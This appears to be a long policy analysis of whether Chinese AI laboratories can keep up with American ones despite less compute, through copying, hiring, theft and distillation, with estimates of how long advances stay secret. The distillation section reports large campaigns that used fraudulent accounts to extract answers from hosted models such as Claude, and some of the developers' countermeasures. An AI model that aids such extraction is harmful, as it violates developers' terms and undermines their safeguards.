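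AI researchers can also test their guesses more easily than bomb designers, who could seldom set off a bomb to check one. A laboratory that doesn't know how its rival did something can try ten versions and keep the best. Trial and error can replace a good deal of tacit knowledge, but every trial uses compute.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Ho asks how a laboratory could keep up with a leader that has ten times its compute. This gap is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The laboratory with less compute can invent better methods, copy the leader's methods, or distil the leader's models. But it catches up only if it gains more from these improvements than the leader does, because a discovery that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the leader's advantage at ten to one.

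Ho thinks that richer laboratories are probably better placed to invent new methods. AI companies use most of their compute on experiments, so a company with more compute can test more ideas. Richer laboratories can also pay more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed the modern language model, the reasoning model and the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size. However, a shortage of compute does encourage laboratories to use it efficiently, and DeepSeek has invented methods that Ho admires. A rich laboratory may also avoid risky ideas, since a failed training run costs it more.

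Copying saves the poorer laboratory the expense of searching for new methods. But even if it understood a new method on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep working during those months. The leader can also copy the rival, most easily if the rival publishes its models. Ho adds that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them the research, though some of those experiments may be attempts to work out what the leaders did. He doubts that copying makes up for anything close to a tenfold disadvantage.

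Distillation is more promising because it clearly helps the follower more. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Ordinary training would have needed several times as much compute to match their results on a test of graduate-level science, and at least a hundred times as much on a mathematics test. The difference suggests that the savings depend heavily on the test. Broader evidence is scarce. Olmo 3, an open model whose makers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time.

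Distillation has limits as well. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, and a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved only 28.9 percent. Distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere. To reason well in many settings, a model probably also needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error, and the follower has to pay for that itself. The leader can also withhold its best models from customers. Ho guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

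Another estimate is similar, though both rest on thin evidence. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America's sixteenfold advantage in training compute should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases roughly half of that lead. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, halving it is like cutting the ratio from 16 to 4, so distillation would be worth about a fourfold increase in compute.

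Taking the three methods together, Ho concludes that a laboratory with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though he doesn't rule it out if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. Published research mainly helps with copying, which he rates as a weak way to catch up. The stronger way depends on access to finished models. If he is right, a government that wanted to slow a rival with little compute would gain more by controlling who can query the best models than by controlling who can read papers.

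### How short of compute China is

Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips, runs a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that its computing capacity is equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. They counted the cooling units in satellite pictures, calculated how much heat the units could remove and so how much power the computers could draw, and then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were there.

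The method gives a wide range for Horinger, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range would be only about an eighth the size of Colossus 2. Horinger is also growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will have 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

However, two building sites don't give the ratio between two countries' total compute. ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts China's total in spring 2026 at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100s, of which Horinger would be about 3 percent. The Institute for Progress, whose figures ServerNews reports, puts the total at 4.6 million for late 2026, including about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad. It expects 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 percent of it from American-designed chips.

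China could not easily replace those chips with its own. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data fast enough. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

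Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagrees that China is short. Huang argues that it makes 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips and could simply connect four or ten times as many of them, since it has cheap energy. ChinaTalk answers that this figure covers the chips in cars and washing machines, which cannot train a large model, and that China's output of suitable chips is only about a million. Those are also divided among competing companies. Huang is right that many weak chips can do the work of fewer strong ones, but China would need far more weak chips than it makes. (Nvidia would also like to sell to China.)

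### Ideas against compute

Some recent evidence suggests that compute matters less than Ho thinks. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer.

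IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives some of Kaplan's figures comparing models' general ability with their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first and usually largest stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, and o3 has 0.902, but on Anthropic's index of ability they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 must therefore have come mostly from later training, especially reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so these figures don't show that compute was unimportant.

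A more general estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues. They put the results of many tests on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test, then used data on training compute to separate the effect of more compute from that of better software. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. "Software" here includes better training data as well as better algorithms, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. A rival could therefore know every algorithm and still lack part of the gain.

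Other estimates of the rate differ a lot. An earlier paper by Ho and others found a factor of 3 a year for the period up to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, found a factor of 16 to 60 for more recent models. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the high figure depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used enormous amounts of compute inefficiently, so later models could easily match them with much less.

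If the compute needed to match today's best model falls by a factor of *r* each year, a laboratory with a tenth of the compute needs log 10 / log *r* years to match it. This assumes that the laboratory learns every new method immediately and that its compute stays the same.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
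| 60 times | 7 months |

These times are calculated, and measured lags may differ. But the calculations show how fast progress in methods erodes an advantage in compute, provided the rival gets the methods.

Clever researchers may not be enough for a country short of chips, because finding better methods also takes compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With equal labour and a tenth of the compute, a laboratory would improve its software only about 35 percent as fast. To make up the difference with people, it would need six to seven times as much research labour. The exponents are rough guesses, but if they are anywhere near right, Kaplan and Ho can both be correct, since better methods would produce most of the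 progress but finding many of them would take compute.

This makes withholding methods more valuable. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and learns each new method a year late. If software efficiency grows by a factor of *a* each year and everyone's compute by a factor of *c*, the rival reaches the leader's present level after (log 10 + log *a*) / (log *a* + log *c*) years. The table compares two worlds where overall progress is twelvefold a year but has different causes.

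| | Software 6×, compute 2× | Software 1.5×, compute 8× |
|---|---|---|
| Lag if the rival learns methods at once | 11 months | 11 months |
| Lag if it learns them a year late | 20 months | 13 months |
| Delay from withholding | 9 months | 2 months |

A year of secrecy delays the rival by about nine months if most progress comes from methods, but by only two if most comes from compute. A leak shortens the leader's lead by the same amount. A stolen method that cuts the compute needed for training to a sixth would help Huawei as much as expanding Horinger from 81,000 H100s to nearly half a million. The delay estimates assume that the rival finds nothing on its own, so the real delay would be shorter with capable Chinese laboratories at work.

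A rival with little compute might gain less from a leaked method if the method works properly only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each word. The design might save 10 percent in a run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If the benefit rises by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute, a run of 10^24 would still be about 3.1 times as efficient. A rival with a tenth of the compute would keep most of the benefit, and only one with far less compute would lose it.

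In November 2026 the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company removed much of the explanation from the published report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

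## By what routes does a determined adversary get what is withheld?

Anthropic left its explanation out of that report, but a rival might still piece some of it together from papers, former employees or the models' behaviour. Most routes to withheld research are lawful. A rival can get ideas from papers, gain skill by hiring experienced people, and learn how a hosted model behaves from its answers, but it can get the weights only by downloading or stealing them.

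### Reading the literature

The easiest route is to read open sources, and China has organised this work as a profession for decades. Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, who wrote a Chinese manual on collecting defence technology information in 1991, estimated that open sources could meet about 80 percent of the need for such information. This rule of thumb came long before AI companies began to withhold their best methods.

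In April 2024 Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues, most of them at Meta's laboratory in Paris, published a method for training language models to predict several words ahead instead of one. Eight months later DeepSeek released its V3 model, which used a modified version of the method, and credited Gloeckle's paper. DeepSeek reported that V3 could write about 1.8 times as fast by predicting two words at a time.

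The paper gave DeepSeek an idea and some evidence that it worked, and DeepSeek's own engineers did the remaining work. To close this route, the US government would have had to stop an American company from publishing work done largely in France, although export controls normally exempt such research. Even that might not have helped much, because a group that included researchers at a Chinese university had published a related method in 2020. DeepSeek also published its modification, so American laboratories could read about the improvement for free.

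### Downloading open weights

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built ChatBIT on an early version of Llama, Meta's family of open models. The six researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, hoping to use it for intelligence work and operational decisions. They claimed it beat some models about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this.

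Meta's licence forbade military use, which made no practical difference once the researchers had the weights. But no one can learn how to train the next model just from having the weights.

Llama probably didn't save the Chinese military much time. Meta released its first 13-billion-parameter Llama in February 2023, and the Chinese company Baichuan released an open model of the same size that July. If the researchers behind ChatBIT had not had Llama, they could have started from Baichuan's model at most five months later. ChatBIT was also only a small experiment.

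Only withholding the weights would have closed this route. The Biden administration's rule on model weights, issued in January 2025, did not restrict open models, and the Trump administration dropped the whole rule four months later. A ban on American releases would now deprive a Chinese military laboratory of even less, because it can download Kimi K3 instead.

### Hiring and joint research

Researchers who change employers take with them tacit knowledge that papers leave out. They also remember failed experiments, which laboratories seldom publish. In early 2025, for example, ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui to run basic AI research. He had spent about 17 years at Google and led its work on neural machine translation.

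The best-known figures on where such people work come from MacroPolo, a think tank that traced researchers with leading papers at NeurIPS. In 2019, 29 percent of all these researchers had earned their first degree in China, but only 11 percent worked there. By 2022, the figures were 47 and 28 percent. Even if everyone working in China had also earned their first degree there, at least 62 percent of the Chinese-trained researchers worked abroad in 2019 and at least 40 percent did in 2022.

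Most of the change probably came from young researchers who never left China. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment looked up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been working in the US in 2019, and found 87 of them still at American universities or companies. That same year, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

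Governments have few good ways to close this route. A company can sue a former employee who takes documents, but it can't remove what the employee has learned, and California doesn't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. The US can refuse visas to Chinese students, which keeps them from learning in American laboratories. But it also keeps them in China, where nearly nine in ten of the people Carnegie traced might not otherwise have worked.

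Joint research spreads skills without anyone changing jobs. In 2015 four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing invented the residual network, a design that made it practical to train neural networks more than a hundred layers deep. Three of them later joined or founded Chinese companies, while Kaiming He, the first author, moved to the US. The paper became one of the most cited in science, and an American company owned the laboratory, so it is hard to say whether China or the US gained more.

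Funding rules are the main restriction on research with Chinese co-authors. In 2025 the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China counted more than 1,400 papers from the previous two years that had both Pentagon funding and Chinese co-authors. The count covered all fields, not only AI, and more than half of the papers involved institutions tied to China's defence research. But most of the results were open to any reader, so a ban on co-authorship would withhold only what the Chinese authors learned by working with Americans, and nobody has measured that.

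### Distilling hosted models

A laboratory can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. This usually breaks a contract, but it is less clear whether it breaks a law. The laboratory can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work.

The technique is ordinary, and American companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that the use of American models to train Chinese ones has spread from Chinese universities into industry. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the technique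 is appealing because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it repeatedly.

In February 2026 American companies disclosed much larger operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's answers without permission. In September Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign roughly nine times as large as the other three combined, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

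| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million, May to July | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 12 million, in 14 days of July | September 2026 |

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill its own R1 into smaller models. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have been more than enough for a similar exercise if most were usable. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek look like a modest supplement, though some were requests for Claude to grade answers, and a few thousand well-chosen examples may be enough to teach a narrow skill.

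Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. So a laboratory can start learning from a rival's model within a day of its release, whereas Ho estimated that training with a newly copied method takes about three months.

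In a memo to the House committee on 12 February, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had continued taking material from ChatGPT over the previous year, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). It said most of the hostile distillation it saw seemed to come from China, and some from Russia. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, and did not limit its complaint to China.

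Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic says it matched account data to particular researchers and checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against that company's public product plans, but Anthropic has a commercial reason to want the practice stopped. Official support came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of distilling American models since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

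### Washington's response

*Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, the main report of the House Select Committee on China, published on 16 April 2026, discusses distillation alongside chip smuggling and China's lawful purchases of chips and chipmaking equipment. The committee wants Congress to define "adversarial distillation" as a controlled transfer of technology, and the Justice Department to consider prosecutions for industrial espionage. It also asks the Commerce Department to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to the firms on it. The committee concedes that it uses the word "steal" broadly and that existing law does not clearly cover some of the conduct.

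A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, issued a memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department sent a cable asking its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. TechRadar reports that the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

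The main bill is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which two Republican congressmen introduced on 15 April. According to a summary by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, the State Department would assess which foreign entities are extracting the abilities of closed American models and publish a list of them. The government could then put them on the Entity List or impose sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, and the Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* that it would cost $35 million through 2031. The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) called on the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

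The executive branch has threatened more than it has done. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the government had listed nobody for distillation by mid-October. Listing might not achieve much. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, and 20 months later the intelligence agencies named it among the companies distilling American models. A company that already uses fraudulent accounts has no obvious reason to stop when another rule forbids it to buy.

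The developers' own defences address this route more directly. In October Anthropic stopped customers from altering the earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. A bill from the same month would have a federal standards agency and the industry write voluntary standards for detecting distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. However, every extra check also affects honest customers, and Toner told the Senate that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

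### How much does copying explain?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The House committee goes further, arguing that China could not field a competitive AI industry without stolen model capabilities and Western hardware. But the published evidence mostly covers how much the Chinese laboratories collected. Showing how much they gained would require comparing a model trained with American models' answers to one trained without them, and only the laboratories could run that test.

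Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed the official's account, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The best evidence for their view is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason by trial and error, without being shown worked answers. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent during this training, and researchers elsewhere soon reproduced the effect on smaller models. DeepSeek had therefore found a way to train a model to reason without distilling another one.

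The experiment does not fully rule out that DeepSeek distilled American models, because R1-Zero started from V3, which might already have been trained on their output. DeepSeek wrote in *Nature* in 2025 that it trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. If so, some distillation happens by accident, and OpenAI could prevent it only by stopping its customers from posting ChatGPT's answers.

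The dispute over Kimi K3 is similar. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable, but CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) notes that he did not explain how the government knew. Moonshot attributes the model's improvement to changes in its architecture. The timing gives some reason to doubt the accusation, since Fable was offline for everyone from 12 June until 1 July and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, which can be short.

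When American officials complained about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. Critics in the US add that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models on other people's writing, mostly without permission. This is a fair complaint about double standards, but it doesn't affect how much time distillation saves.

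Toner warned against making policy as if China's advances came only from theft. That seems right on this evidence, including the Hoover figures on DeepSeek's staff. But skilled people are also best able to use what they copy. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

### Theft

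An insider can take what a company never shows customers. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. In 2023 Ding founded another company, Zhisuan, and prosecutors said documents showed plans to reproduce Google's computing platform for China's needs.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The House committee cited the case in April as the first American conviction for AI-related economic espionage, but the judge has since set the espionage counts aside because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Business Today (2026)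 reports that the theft convictions stood, and that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered more than $189,000 in restitution.

The files described how to make thousands of chips work as one machine, engineering knowledge that a rival would struggle to get from papers. They did not include a finished model. Some concerned chips that Google designs for itself, so a startup in China could not have used everything directly.

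Intruders have also obtained ideas. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum the year before and taken details about the design of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models. Weights can leak too. In February 2023 Meta gave the first Llama only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network.

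Limits on publication do nothing to stop theft and may make it more attractive, since a rival has no need to steal what it can read. Protection against theft depends on who inside the company can open which files and how quickly anyone notices a large copy being made. A Senate bill introduced on 29 September would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet staff and protect model weights, and to report acute security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*.

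### What a rival does when a route closes

A rival that loses one route can usually turn to another, although the replacement may be slower or use more compute.

| Closed route | What the rival loses | Likely replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Open literature | Ideas, and proof that they work | Its own experiments, or recruits who know the method |
| American open weights | A working model to adapt | Chinese open weights |
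| Hiring from American laboratories | Skill and memory of failures | Researchers trained in China, and more trial and error |
| Joint research | Skill | Hiring |
| Distillation | A model's behaviour | Reinforcement learning on its own chips, or another company's model |
| Theft | Code, designs or weights | Any of the others, more slowly |

Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The claim rests on one anonymous source, but it is the most direct evidence so far that closing a route to American models has slowed a Chinese laboratory.

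Z.AI kept releasing models, however. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If the claim is even partly true, Z.AI replaced some of what it had lost with its own research.

Compute is harder to replace. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The same source thought the rule could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that blocking distillation would soon slow some laboratories' intermediate releases, while the limits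 on computing would have a major effect on the large training runs behind flagship models. Chan expects the gap between Chinese models and the best American ones to widen in the near term.

The two measures also reinforce each other, because a laboratory that can no longer distil needs more compute to learn the same skills by trial and error. Suppose a laboratory could acquire a skill in two months by distillation, five by its own experiments, or eight by hiring. Blocking distillation would delay it by three months, as long as it had the chips for the experiments. Blocking only hiring would cause no delay, because the laboratory could still use distillation.

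## How long does an AI advance stay out of a rival's reach?

The months in that example are invented. Real figures are scarce because measuring a delay means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The most careful attempt to estimate one concerns GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. OpenAI did not release the weights or training code, but it soon began to offer hosted access.

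In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how other groups obtained models like GPT-3. By late 2022 he had done nine case studies, including one of GPT-3, and built a database of dates, costs, team sizes and publication decisions. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used all its parameters on every word and took at least 10^23 operations to train. Seven of the nine models qualified. Many of his figures are best guesses, usually with a range he was 90 percent sure contained the true value.

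DeepMind, a sister company of Google, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Most people had to wait far longer for a comparable model they could run themselves. Meta published OPT-175B, a deliberate copy that was about as good as GPT-3, 23 months after the paper, and researchers could request its weights. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, also tried to copy GPT-3 but only reached 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

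Cottier ranks compute as the main obstacle and skilled people as the second. He estimates that an average project of this kind spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. Ideas and data mattered less because most of the ideas were public and the data was comparatively cheap.

DeepMind and Google were an exception. They already had the chips, engineers and data, and Cottier thinks they were delayed mainly because they didn't realise how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably language models improve as they grow. Publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up the models that followed. Much of that publicity had little to do with the paper. Excitement rose most when people with access to the hosted model began posting demonstrations on Twitter.

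### What the GPT-3 papers gave away

Cottier also asked what would have happened if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor an earlier one on scaling laws. His best guess is that another group would have either discovered the scaling laws or built a model as capable as GPT-3 about six months later. His 90 percent range is one to 18 months.

Part of the evidence is Cottier's estimate of how far GPT-3 was ahead of its time, which combines three figures. A trend line through the training compute of earlier models reached GPT-3's level 25 months after GPT-3 did. But the largest models usually use much more compute than average, and allowing for that reduced the gap to two months. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory guessed that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories towards large models about a year earlier than they would otherwise have moved. Cottier weighted these figures at 30,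 50 and 20 percent respectively, which puts GPT-3 about 11 months ahead of expectations.

His estimate for the papers is lower, with good reason. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that the Gopher team had started scaling up language models soon after his move, before GPT-3 prompted an extra push from within the organisation.

Cottier's six-month estimate is a careful judgement about a single model, so it is weak evidence on its own. If it is right, Gopher would have arrived 13 months after GPT-3 instead of seven, nearly doubling OpenAI's lead over its strongest rival. Across Cottier's full range, the gap would have been between eight and 25 months. The delay would probably have been shorter for groups that lacked the compute to act on the papers anyway.

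What OpenAI did withhold caused much shorter delays, by Cottier's estimates, than keeping both papers secret would have.

| Kept back | Who had to wait | Best guess of the delay | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training code | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training data, and code to prepare it | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
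| Both papers (hypothetical) | Any other group | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |

The delays from withheld code were short partly because other companies published substitutes. OpenAI didn't explain how it had spread training over so many chips, but Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people train large models, published software for doing this, called Megatron-LM. Meta and EleutherAI both used it.

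Developers can also delay publishing a paper. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine, both partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thinks this slowed other groups significantly, but he gives no figure. A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the months before publication were nerve-racking, because it would have been very damaging if somebody else had published first.

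Gopher's late publication also makes DeepMind look slower than it was. DeepMind finished the model in December 2020 but didn't announce it until December 2021. An outsider going by announcements would have concluded that DeepMind needed 19 months to beat GPT-3, when it had needed seven. A government that judges a secretive rival by what the rival publishes could easily make the same mistake.

### GPT-2 and o1

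The staged release of GPT-2 is a rare case where we can almost see how long withholding a model delays others. OpenAI announced the model and published the paper in February 2019, but released only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

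In August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published a full-size substitute, which they trained with about $50,000 worth of donated cloud computing. One of them later told Shevlane that with Nvidia's code and enough money, a high school student could have done it.

OpenAI's decision therefore delayed people who wanted to download a model of that size, and couldn't train one, by about six months. A state with its own laboratory could have trained a model from the description in the paper, at a cost that would be small for any government, and would have waited only as long as the training took. Nvidia trained a language model more than five times as large that summer.

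OpenAI withheld much more about o1, its first reasoning model. When it released a preview on 12 September 2024, it published no paper on the training method and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. But it did announce that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and that its answers improved with more training and with more time to think.

DeepSeek showed a reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks after the o1 preview, and published R1 on 20 January 2025. The newsletter Interconnects credits it with moving to reasoning models faster than many American companies. R1 passed several test scores that the o1 preview had been the first to reach 4.3 months earlier. However, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that R1 was still 12 points behind o1 on a composite of tests for that period's reasoning models. An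 updated R1 closed that gap in May, 8.5 months after the o1 preview.

DeepSeek caught up in ten weeks if that means having the same kind of model, four months if it means reaching some of the same scores, and eight and a half months if it means doing equally well overall. Meanwhile, OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and in Epoch AI's comparison no Chinese model had passed o3 by the end of that year.

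DeepSeek also had public research to build on by September. Cloutier and colleagues note that every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models think longer by the middle of 2024. After R1 came out, Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI had little reason to flatter a competitor, so this is good evidence that DeepSeek found those ideas independently, though only after hearing that there was something to find.

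### Knowing that it can be done

Suppose a laboratory is considering an idea that would cost $50 million to test and be worth $150 million if it succeeded. The laboratory gives the idea a 20 percent chance of working, which makes the expected return $30 million, so it spends the money on something else. Then a competitor starts selling a product that could work only if the idea is sound. The laboratory still doesn't know the method and may fail to find it, but if it now puts its chances at 80 percent, the expected return rises to $120 million and it goes ahead with the test.

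Secrecy about the method can still make the search take longer. Suppose that only one of ten plausible designs works, and each takes a month to test. A laboratory testing them one at a time will need 5.5 months on average, while one with enough chips and staff to test five at once will need 1.5 months. This secrecy therefore delays a poor rival more than a rich one.

Hosted access also tends to help rivals narrow down a model's plausible designs. They can roughly estimate its size from its price and speed, and may be able to infer from its mistakes how its developer trained it. OpenAI itself had named the general technique behind o1.

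Even if a developer keeps a finished model secret, rumours may spread. Cottier found a 2020 article that seems to describe OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or early work on it, 11 months before OpenAI announced it. Reuters reported on the project behind o1, code-named Strawberry, two months before OpenAI released the model.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Most current measurements compare open models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI does both with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that since 2023 the best open models had taken an average of 3.5 months to match the best closed ones, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap disappeared for a time in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

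For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model then available and looked for the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It grows to six if the open model has to score higher than the model it is catching up with. The two figures differ because test scores are noisy. The looser rule counts an open model as caught up unless it is significantly worse, so a less precise index would make it look closer to the frontier. Since four months is well within the earlier range, the small rise since October could easily be chance.

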